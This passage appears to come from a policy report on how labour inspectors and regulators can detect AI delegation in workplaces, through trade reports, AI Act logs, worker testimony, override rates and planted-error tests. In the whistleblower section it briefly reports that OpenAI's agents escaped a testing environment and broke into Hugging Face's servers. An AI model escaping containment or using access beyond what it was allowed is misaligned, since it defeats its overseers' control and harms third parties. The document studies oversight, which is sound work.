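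The report is much harder to alter than a notice on a website, because the regulator has a copy. The firm must promptly tell the regulator about any mistake it discovers, and must regularly compare its own trading records with samples of its reports that the regulator sends back. The exchange and the seller's firm also have records of the trade, so a false price or quantity would soon stand out. But neither knows whether Weber or a program chose the shares, so fields 57 and 59 are the hardest for outsiders to check.

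### Why trading comes first

A trade suits this kind of reporting because it is a single event with an exact time, price and quantity. A dismissal is harder to report this way because it can involve several steps over months. The retail chain's board may have decided in March to cut forty jobs, a personnel officer may have chosen sales and absences as the criteria in April, the software may have ranked the staff in May, and the manager may have clicked in June. Any of these steps could count as the decision, so a form with a single box for the decider would let the chain choose which one to report.

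Investment firms also need a licence, already trade electronically and have long had to report their trades to regulators, who check the data for market abuse. Adding two fields to an existing report costs less than creating a new one. But EU firms spend an estimated €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year on reporting under these and two related sets of rules, according to *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters.

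Even in trading, AI is making the one-box answer less informative. The industry body FMSB (2026) says AI is most commonly used in small modules within larger systems, for example to predict a price or recommend an exchange, and that these systems remain under human supervision. If Weber chooses the carmaker because a module forecast a rise of 6 per cent, field 57 contains her name and the forecast appears nowhere in the report.

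The code that identifies an algorithm is also only as useful as the firm's list of what its codes mean. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the best firms recorded each algorithm's objectives, owner, operator and risk limits. Others kept sparse or incomplete lists, which didn't identify who operated an algorithm or were slow to be updated, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys reports. A regulator who asks such a firm about a code like ROUTER07 may not get a useful answer.

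The EU and the UK are both simplifying their reporting rules, which gives some evidence of how useful regulators find fields 57 and 59. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, has listed optional fields that national authorities should stop prioritising because supervisors don't use them or can get the information elsewhere. The list, in ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026), includes the flag for short sales and several details of options, but not fields 57 and 59. ESMA has not yet decided what the replacement for today's reports will contain, and Linklaters expects it to start in the second half of 2031 at the earliest.

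The UK will introduce its new transaction reporting system on 3 April 2028 and expects it to save firms more than £100 million a year, according to the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026). Trading venues will be able to enter the code NPEX in the decision-maker fields of their reports to show that a human made the decision without naming that person, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) explains. The reports will still distinguish between humans and algorithms, which is what matters for measuring delegation across a whole market, and this distinction reveals nothing about any individual employee.

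### What software logs contain

Notices and trade reports depend on what someone at the firm chooses to enter, while logs are automatic. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These systems include software for selecting job applicants and for decisions on promotion or dismissal. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's supplier and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

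Once these rules apply to the retail chain, its log for one of the forty employees might contain four entries:

1. At 09:02:10 the system reads the employee's sales figures, absences and customer ratings.
2. At 09:02:11 it gives her a score of 62 and puts her on the list.
3. At 09:14:05 the manager opens her file.
4. At 09:15:40 the manager approves her dismissal.

The log shows where the list came from, since the employee was on it twelve minutes before the manager opened her file. It also records what information the system used, what it recommended and who approved the recommendation. It can't show whether the manager read the file during the 95 seconds between the last two entries.

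A careful manager can also look careless in a log if he studied the files on paper beforehand. If he asked a different AI which criteria to use for the cuts, any record of that conversation would be with another company.

The Act leaves most details of logging to the supplier. Logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the Act does not specifically require them to prove that somebody considered a case. It sets stricter requirements for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act does not require a similar entry for dismissals.

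The software writes the log, but the chain's administrators may be able to edit it, delete it or switch logging off. One defence is to send an outsider a digital fingerprint of the log every evening, which is a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing a single entry produces a different string, so if the chain alters Tuesday's log a month later, the fingerprint no longer matches. The outsider can discover this without having held a copy of anyone's personal data. Greece's digital work card protects working-time records more simply, by sending the data to the government as it arises.

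Neither method helps if the entries were misleading when they were recorded. A programmer could write a script that opens each file for two minutes before the manager approves it. The log would then appear to show reviews that never took place, and the outsider would still receive a genuine fingerprint of it.

### Who can demand the logs

Six months is a short time for an employment dispute. If the retail chain dismisses a cashier in January and she first hears about the software in August, the chain may already have lawfully deleted the log. Investment firms must keep their records for five years, and ESMA proposes to keep that period while shortening the time for which firms must routinely correct old reports. If the chain had to keep its logs for longer, it would need some extra storage and would also hold personal data about its staff for longer, which data protection law discourages.

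Article 74 of the AI Act gives the authorities that enforce it full access to the supplier's documentation and to the data used to develop the system, where they need it. They can see the source code only if it is necessary to assess whether the system complies and other checks have proved insufficient. The article also lets them use certain powers from EU product-safety law remotely, including the power to inspect without notice. But these authorities mainly check whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The source code may help to explain how the software ranked the cashiers, but it contains nothing about how the manager used the ranking.

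Building its own software instead of buying it does not exempt a chain from the Act. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering a system once a company puts it into service for its "own use", with a narrow exception for scientific research. The OECD points out that the Act covers only some of the software that firms use to manage workers, so a chain that ranks its staff with an ordinary spreadsheet formula, which is not AI, may not have to keep a log.

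The authority can use these powers only if it knows the system exists. One way it can find out is through Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. An employer that ignores this duty is unlikely to report itself, and its staff will probably be the next to notice.

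## Workers and staff as witnesses

Labour inspectors depend heavily on people inside a workplace to tell them where to look. In the mid-2000s, complaints prompted roughly three-quarters of US federal investigations into unpaid wages. The share fell to about half over the following decade because the Labor Department sent more investigators to industries where employers often underpaid workers but few workers complained.

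Complaints can also change an employer's calculation. The furniture workshop with the faulty dust extractors faced a 5 per cent chance of a visit each year. Suppose the workshop has 40 workers, each with a 2 per cent chance of complaining in a given year, and inspectors follow up every complaint.

1. The chance that one particular worker stays silent is 0.98.
2. The chance that all 40 stay silent is 0.98^40, or about 0.45.
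3. The chance of at least one complaint, and so of a visit, is about 55 per cent.

If inspectors still notice the fault on 60 per cent of their visits, a fine of about $15,000 is now enough to make the breach unprofitable, down from $167,000. They would probably notice it more often, because the complaint tells them which machine to examine. In a workshop with five workers, the chance of a complaint is below 10 per cent.

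The calculation assumes that each worker decides independently whether to speak up. If the owner dismisses the first person who complains, the other 39 are less likely to speak up. In *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers* (2009), Annette Bernhardt, Ruth Milkman and colleagues surveyed 4,387 low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Among those who had complained to their employer or tried to form a union, 43 per cent reported illegal retaliation. A fifth of all the workers had kept quiet about a serious problem in the previous year, and half of these were afraid of losing their jobs.

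Most breaches therefore never reach an inspector. David Weil and Amanda Pyles estimated in *Why Complain?* (2005) that there were about 130 overtime violations in the United States for every complaint. Some workers also risk more than others by complaining. A cleaner whose work permit depends on her employer risks her right to stay in the country, and one without a permit may fear the inspector more than the employer. Under Convention No. 81, inspectors' other duties must not interfere with their main ones, which is a reason to keep them away from immigration enforcement. A union representative can complain for a whole department without exposing any one person, but many of the workplaces with the worst conditions have no union.

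### What workers can see of the software that manages them

Workers managed by software can also be witnesses to AI delegation. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) reports survey findings from Eurofound, an EU research agency. Of workers in the EU, 19 per cent said that software monitored their performance, 18 per cent that it allocated their tasks and 10 per cent that it set their working hours. These shares are much smaller than the 79 per cent of European firms with such tools in the OECD survey. Both sets of figures can be right, since a firm may use a tool on only a few of its staff, and workers who don't know about the software will answer no.

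Call-centre workers in Britain know a good deal about AI's effects. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 of them and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81 per cent of the agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically includes "sentiment analysis", software that rates the mood of a conversation. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but AI can now score all of them. According to the representatives, the results can affect the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 per cent.

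Some call-centre agents have seen their scores drop without explanation. Managers and software suppliers usually assure them that the system analyses only the technical content of a call. Many agents suspect that it also responds to tone or accent, but their suspicion is weak evidence because they cannot see the scoring criteria. Many managers don't understand the scoring well either, so an inspector might not learn much more by questioning them.

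Agents are better witnesses to what happens after a call is scored. Even without knowing how the software works, they know whether they could ask a manager to review a call, how long the reply took and whether the score changed. In some of the call centres a manager reviews calls on request, while in others a review is hard to get. If thirty agents in one centre independently tell an inspector that their manager said the score could not be changed, that is good evidence that the software decides, whatever the company's policy is.

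### Three investigations

Investigators in Italy, the Netherlands and California have shown what can be proved once workers' experience leads to a company's own records.

In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the food delivery companies Foodinho (part of Glovo) and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each. Their systems scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the results, according to OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026). The authority had inspected Foodinho on site in 2019, so it did not have to rely on what riders could see on their phones.

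The authority's later case against Foodinho followed the death of a 26-year-old rider, who was hit by a car during a delivery in Florence in October 2022 and died in hospital. After his death, the company sent him a message saying it had deactivated his account for not complying with its terms. Newspapers reported this, and the authority opened an investigation on its own initiative. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully handling the data of more than 35,000 riders. Like the injury at the factory in Pennsylvania, the message alerted outsiders, and the investigation went well beyond the case that prompted it. Riders had presumably received similar messages before, but nobody outside had paid much attention.

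Uber drivers used the GDPR to seek information about how the company made decisions about them. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them and, for decisions covered by Article 22, to meaningful information about the logic involved. The organisation normally has a month to reply. James Farrar, a former Uber driver, founded Worker Info Exchange to help drivers make these requests and pool the results. When drivers considered Uber's replies incomplete, they sued in Amsterdam, where its European business is based. One result was the appeal court's 2023 ruling that Uber's human review was largely symbolic.

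A driver who makes a data request receives information about only one person. Drivers who pool their data can answer questions that none could answer alone, such as whether people with similar ratings and hours receive similar amounts of work. But the drivers who send requests may not be typical. If most have lost their accounts, their data will show little about how often Uber's reviewers overrule the software and keep a driver on.

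Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota that applies to them, and has banned quotas that prevent workers from taking their breaks. In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, or about $100 per violation. A local organisation for warehouse workers had helped with the investigation. Amazon denied having fixed quotas, because it assessed workers partly by comparing them with each other, and said it would appeal.

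The violations concerned missing written notices. An investigator can establish that by asking workers whether they received one and asking Amazon for copies, much as an inspector could check whether a workshop had posted its hours. A missing notice doesn't show how much of the decision to discipline a slow worker Amazon left to its software, and the fines in Italy didn't measure that either. Of the three investigations, only the Dutch case depended on whether humans had made the decisions, and the drivers had to pay for years of litigation themselves or find someone else to fund it.

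### What the new rules give workers and inspectors

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation and a human review. Platforms must also tell workers, their representatives and, on request, the authorities about the automated systems they use.

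The directive's provision on reviewers may be the most useful one for an inspector. It requires platforms to give reviewers the training and authority to overrule the software, and protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. A reviewer who has rejected 50 of the software's recommendations therefore has less to fear from telling an inspector what the manager thought of those rejections. The protection helps less when a reviewer has approved every recommendation without reading it, because her honest answer would incriminate the platform and possibly herself.

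Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. On that day the European Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A rider in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although the courts there must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

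The directive does not protect the cashiers at the retail chain because they don't work through a platform. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, want the EU to fill this gap with the Quality Jobs Act, which is to include a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026 the Commission had not yet proposed the act but hoped to do so in early December. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year. Pannini and Benassi note that the AI Act's requirements for human oversight of algorithmic management apply only from December 2027.

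Aloisi and De Stefano want workers to know which systems their employer uses and which data and criteria shape important decisions. They would give workers an enforceable right to independent human review, require employers to suspend harmful systems and hold employers responsible for software they have bought. They point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. European trade unions go further and demand that humans keep the authority to make employment decisions, according to Finunions.

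The ILO's 2026 convention, which includes a right to a review of certain automated decisions, also applies only to platforms. ILO conventions normally enter into force a year after two states ratify them, so this one is unlikely to bind any government before the middle of 2027.

Representatives need information early to influence how a system works. In many of the British call centres, employers consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software. By then the employer has paid for it, and adding something a representative wants, such as a button for overruling a score, is expensive. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, an OECD experiment in three German firms found that consulting workers improved the quality of their jobs without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are a very small sample, but the result gives employers some reason to doubt that consultation must reduce those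 gains.

Workers could also check what companies declare. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* proposes that companies maintain a public register of every algorithm they use to manage workers. Each entry would specify whether the algorithm's decisions are advisory or decisive, how much authority the people overseeing it have and what training they have received. An inspector alone would find it hard to tell whether "advisory" is true, but workers' records could show which entries to examine first. For example, a delivery company's register might describe its ranking as advisory, while the riders' representative has collected 200 requests for review that all left the ranking unchanged. This wouldn't prove the entry false, since the ranking might have been right each time, but it would give the inspector a reason to start there.

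### Staff who hide their own use of AI

Workers managed by software have a reason to tell an inspector about it. The benefits official with 1,000 applications a day may have a reason to say nothing, particularly if she was the one who started using AI. Suppose her agency has bought no software, and she copies each application into a free chatbot on her phone and signs whatever it suggests. She goes home on time, her manager is pleased with her output and the applicants receive ordinary letters. Nobody else knows she uses the chatbot, and she would lose the most if she reported it.

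Such concealment is common. In a survey of employees in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, some 57 per cent admitted to hiding their use of AI at work and presenting AI-generated work as their own. The figure includes harmless uses, such as polishing an e-mail, so it does not show how many of these people let AI make a decision. It may also be too low, because someone who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it in a questionnaire.

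Employees have good reasons to expect disapproval for using AI. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants for *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025). People expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and others did judge AI users that way. In a simulated hiring task, managers who rarely used AI preferred candidates who did not use it, and frequent users preferred candidates who did. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly suited to the job, so it may fade as more people use AI openly.

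*The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports a similar effect on trust from a series of 13 experiments. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed having used AI, and less still if somebody else exposed it. Employees therefore do better to disclose their AI use only if they will probably be found out. This gives the official a reason to keep quiet, since few people will ever discover what she does with her phone.

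A company can sincerely tell an inspector that humans make all its decisions and still be wrong, because employees may be using AI without disclosing it. Harsher punishment for undisclosed use might stop some employees, but it would give the rest more reason to hide it. A workload that nobody could handle without AI is better evidence, because an agency knows how many files it gives each official.

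Survey researchers have a method for asking about things people want to hide. Suppose 1,000 officials each toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes", and the rest answer truthfully whether they have signed an AI's decision without examining it themselves. Suppose 650 of the 1,000 answer "yes".

1. About 500 officials got heads and answered "yes" because of the coin.
2. The other 150 "yes" answers came from the roughly 500 who got tails.
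3. The share who have signed such a decision is therefore about 150 ÷ 500, or 30 per cent.

Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether a particular official has done it, so an honest answer is fairly safe. But the coin toss makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 officials it could easily be off by six percentage points either way, and with 100 by almost twenty. The method also fails if people who get heads refuse to say "yes" because they don't like how it sounds. An inspectorate could use it to find out which agencies have a problem, but not to prove a breach against any official.

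### People who see only the result

A driver turned down by the haulage company, or a family refused a benefit, has been harmed by the decision and has little to lose by complaining. But they are outside the organisation, and the driver can't tell from his rejection e-mail whether software or a recruiter turned him down.

A call-centre agent can compare scores with the person at the next desk, but the 370 rejected drivers don't know each other. Each could request their data, but few will bother for a job they didn't get, and some will assume they weren't good enough. An inspectorate that waits for complaints will therefore learn more about software that manages staff than about software that rejects applicants, even if the latter affects far more people. To find software that rejects applicants, it would have to choose some employers and agencies to inspect itself, preferably at random.

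Organisations that represent these people can partly make up for this. An advice centre that helps 300 benefit claimants a year may notice that in March the agency started refusing people with irregular incomes, always in the same words. The centre would not know whether new software or a new instruction to staff caused the change, but it could tell an inspector when the refusals began and what to ask the agency about.

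### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Some employees of AI developers know in detail how much of the company's work AI does. Several laws now protect some of them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to a responsible person at the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. EU rules on whistleblowers have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

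The Californian law is aimed at catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reported that her company had let an AI system choose which staff to dismiss would have to rely on other laws for protection. The law also does not list independent evaluators among the people to whom staff can safely report, though evaluators do much of the checking that inspectors would do in a factory.

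OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how uncertain the position of such staff can be. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, to investigate. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examined internal records about the incident. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The dismissals became public on 1 October.

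OpenAI says the dismissed staff broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and a research leader assured staff in an internal memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The company has not published the specific violations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR.

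According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

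The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They write that Balesni, who was working on commitments between companies to keep AI models possible to monitor, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

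In Wang's case, by contrast, OpenAI said the reason was her access to an executive's e-mail. According to the letter, she had received this access for recruitment and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

No public evidence settles which account is right. Disappearing messages would help someone leak designs, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. They also delete the evidence that could have cleared the researchers. OpenAI may have reasons not to publish details about former employees or its models, but without any details outsiders cannot judge whether it would have treated a less inconvenient employee the same way. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and gave it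 until 13 November to answer.

The members of Congress called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers describe staff talking to outsiders because their job required it. Whistleblower laws mostly deal with people who decide to report a danger. They fit less well when an employee answers an evaluator's questions for months and the company later objects to how much the employee disclosed.

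The dispute may already affect people who had no part in it. Korbak and colleagues believe that staff still at OpenAI are now afraid to speak, and ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations and is still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. The researchers are not neutral about the mood at OpenAI, since it has just dismissed them. But whoever is right, staff may become more careful if they can't tell what the three did wrong.

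The public could miss useful warnings if employees are cautious about speaking out. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the letter from Congress, which cites *The New York Times*. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to be released on time. If that is accurate, people inside the company knew of the weakness well before any outsider could have proved it.

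### Questioning staff alone

Convention No. 81 gives a labour inspector several advantages that METR did not have at OpenAI. Besides questioning staff in private, the inspector chooses whom to question. She comes under a legal power rather than by invitation, so the employer cannot end the relationship if it dislikes her questions. A worker who answers her truthfully is helping with an official inquiry and does not have to work out what the company would have allowed him to tell an invited outsider.

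OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. This would let them read many records themselves and rely less on a single contact, though the company could withdraw the promise.

If only one person in a team knows how the dismissal software works, the employer may guess who talked, even after a private interview. Inspectors in a factory can deal with this by questioning everyone on a shift for about the same length of time, including people who know nothing. At a retail chain's head office, they could interview the whole personnel department in the same way, preferably in person, since messages on an employee's phone may not stay private.

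## Testing whether human review is real

A manager who tells an inspector in private that he read all forty files may be lying, or he may honestly remember more reading than he did. The inspector can compare his answer with how long he spent on each file and how often he rejects the AI's recommendations, if the company's software records these. She can also plant known errors in his normal work and see how many he catches. Times and rejection rates are easier to collect, but planted errors are usually much better evidence.

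### Time per decision

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses software that compares the diagnosis on certain claims with a list of diagnoses for which the company considers the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can sign a denial. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal documents, and one former Cigna doctor described denying fifty claims in ten seconds.

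The number of decisions is informative even without the 1.2-second figure. According to an internal scorecard, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022.

1. Two months contain about 40 working days of eight hours, or 320 hours.
2. That is 1,152,000 seconds.
3. She therefore had at most 1,152,000 ÷ 121,000, or about 9.5 seconds, for each claim, even if she did nothing else at work.

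Nobody can study a patient's records in that time, and former employees told ProPublica that the doctors never saw the records.

Cigna replied on its website that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94 per cent of the claims automatically, and that doctors can resubmit a rejected claim with an updated diagnosis code. It also denies that the software involves AI or even algorithms. The software may well be too simple to count as AI, but the same question arises of whether the people who sign its results really review them.

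Patients sued, arguing that Californian law requires licensed doctors, not computers, to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. That would make this judgement a reserved decision. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and wouldn't support the patients' case anyway. It says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

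The court has not yet decided who is right. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides proposed to keep arguing until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

The dispute is partly about what a review must include. A doctor may be able to compare two codes in a few seconds, but cannot read a patient's history that quickly. An inspector can therefore use a short review time as evidence only if the rule specifies what the reviewer must examine. A rule that required only comparing codes would be easy to obey, but the doctor would mostly repeat the software's work and catch few of its mistakes.

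The time a review needs also depends on the decision. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence. For written files, reading speed sets a rough minimum. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word personnel file takes two and a half minutes to read. The manager who approved a cashier's dismissal 95 seconds after opening her file could have read about 380 words of it.

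A long time proves much less, because the file may have been open while the manager took a phone call. Averages can also mislead. If he spends ten seconds on each of 90 files and 28.5 minutes on each of the other ten, his average is a reasonable three minutes, although he has barely looked at the 90. The inspector should look at the individual times and check whether they rise with the length of the file. Someone who spends two minutes on every file, whether it has one page or twelve, is probably not reading them.

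If companies learn that inspectors expect reviews to take at least two minutes, they can program the approval button to stay locked for two minutes while the reviewer answers e-mails. Review times are most useful as evidence when the company recorded them for its own purposes. Cigna, for example, tracked every minute its staff doctors spent on decisions, as Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*. Debby Day, who had worked there for nearly 15 years, says her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. At the time, she was catching errors in patients' files, such as the wrong name or body part.

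An inspector should also ask for any speed targets. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare data to demand repayments from benefit claimants, many employees processed debt notices without reviewing them properly. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A written target of, for example, thirty seconds a file is strong evidence that a whole department isn't reviewing files properly, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

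### Override rates

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that human reviewers change or reject. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The override rate under such a manager will be close to zero, even if advisers read every file and disagree with many of the results.

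A low rate can also be innocent, since a careful reviewer has little to correct if the system is nearly always right. Early advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes account of this. According to a summary on the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO advises that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and also cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The law may in effect treat these reviewers' decisions as solely automated.

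The number of consecutive approvals that should make an inspector suspicious depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it errs in 5 per cent of files and a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of those errors.

1. She overrides 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4 per cent, of the recommendations.
2. The chance that she approves any one file is 0.96, so the chance that she approves n files in a row is 0.96^n.
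3. For 74 files this is 0.96^74, or just under 0.05. There is therefore a 95 per cent chance of at least one override in 74 files.

If the AI errs in only 0.5 per cent of files, the same reviewer overrides 0.4 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one override requires about 750 files. Even a careful manager reviewing forty dismissals would approve them all about 20 per cent of the time with the first AI and 85 per cent of the time with the second. The forty approvals at the retail chain are therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

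This calculation assumes that the reviewer never overrides a correct recommendation. If she wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the correct ones, her override rate with the better AI rises from 0.4 to about 2.4 per cent, and five in six of her overrides are mistakes. She looks more independent, but she makes the decisions worse. The survey cited by Wilson and colleagues found the same problem with AI systems that outperformed people, but gains where the AI was no better than people.

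A company can also fake an override rate. If the inspectorate considers 4 per cent normal, a reviewer can reject every 25th file unread. The ICO, in its guidance *Human review*, asks organisations that use AI to log each override and the reasons for it. This makes faking more work, because a reviewer usually has to read some of a file to invent a plausible reason for rejecting it, though an AI could write the reasons too.

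To interpret an override rate, the inspector needs to know how many of the AI's recommendations were wrong. One way to find out is to have specialists re-examine a random sample of files. If they find 25 wrong recommendations in 500 files, and the reviewers had corrected five of them, the reviewers caught 20 per cent of the errors. But if the AI errs in 0.5 per cent of files, a sample of 500 would contain only two or three errors, so the specialists would have to re-examine thousands of files.

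Appeals are a cheaper source of information but cover few cases. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a denial under its code-matching system. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it was justified. Most patients probably don't have his medical knowledge or persistence, so successful appeals would reveal only some of the wrong denials.

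### Planted errors

An inspectorate that plants errors knows exactly how many there are and where. At the benefits agency, where one official signs 1,000 decisions a day, a test could work like this:

1. Specialists invent several applications with a clear right answer and attach a wrong recommendation to each. In one, for example, the AI counts the same wage twice and recommends refusal.
2. They mix these applications into the official's queue at random times and in the usual format.
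3. They record whether she corrects each recommendation.
4. They withdraw the applications before the agency acts on them.

They also need to add invented applications with correct recommendations, because an official who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

If a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors like these, she misses two in a row only 4 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.20), while someone who never opens the files misses both every time. Missing two planted errors is therefore slightly stronger evidence that the files aren't being reviewed than 74 approvals in a row with the less accurate AI, or 750 with the better one. The test is equally informative however accurate the AI is, because it doesn't depend on waiting for the AI to make a mistake.

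But few reviewers either study everything or study nothing. An official who properly studies half of her files, and approves the others unread, catches about 40 per cent of the planted errors. One who studies 96 files out of 1,000, which is all the benefits official had time for, catches about 8 per cent. Two planted errors don't separate these people very well, but ten do much better:

| Share of files studied | Planted errors caught on average | Chance of missing both of two | Chance of catching at least seven of ten |
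|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 4% | 88% |
| Half | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| 96 in 1,000 | 8% | 85% | Almost zero |

With a pass mark of seven out of ten, about one careful reviewer in eight would fail, so an inspectorate shouldn't punish anyone for a single bad result. It can be more confident about a whole department. If thirty officials each get ten planted errors and together catch 30 of the 300, chance is not a plausible explanation for the low score.

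The mistakes Day found at Cigna would make good planted errors. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. A doctor has a fair chance of noticing such a mistake, but only by reading the file.

### Airport screeners and laboratories

Pistillo and colleagues point out that US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport security, projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of staff checking real luggage and measures how often they spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples from real patients alongside samples whose correct results only the testers know. Laboratories that don't take part face sanctions.

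These cases are easier than most decisions about people because whether a suitcase contains a gun does not depend on who is looking, and the composition of the blood sample is known. The laboratory test also hides only the right answer, so staff who recognise the test sample may handle it with unusual care.

Testing is also of limited use if nobody tracks the results. In a 2016 audit, the US Government Accountability Office called on the security agency to make sure its testing data were complete and to use them fully to improve training and operations. An agency that planted errors in benefit files would have to do the same.

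The ICO's AI guidance lists "mystery shopping exercises" among the options for organisations to consider. These use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. This is advice, so an organisation can decline.

### What experiments have found

Researchers who study human oversight also often use planted errors, as in the experiment with radiologists and mammograms. In a 2021 experiment, also described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients presented in short texts. Some saw recommendations from a machine-learning system, with various kinds of explanation. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A company that shows its reviewers the reasons for each score may therefore get less scrutiny. An inspector shouldn't accept an explanation on the screen as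 a sign that a reviewer considered it.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,400 professionals on recruitment and lending decisions. Some received AI recommendations and others did not. Only one of the two AI systems was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fairer system than the unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If human review filtered out discrimination, they should have rejected the unfair system's recommendations more often.

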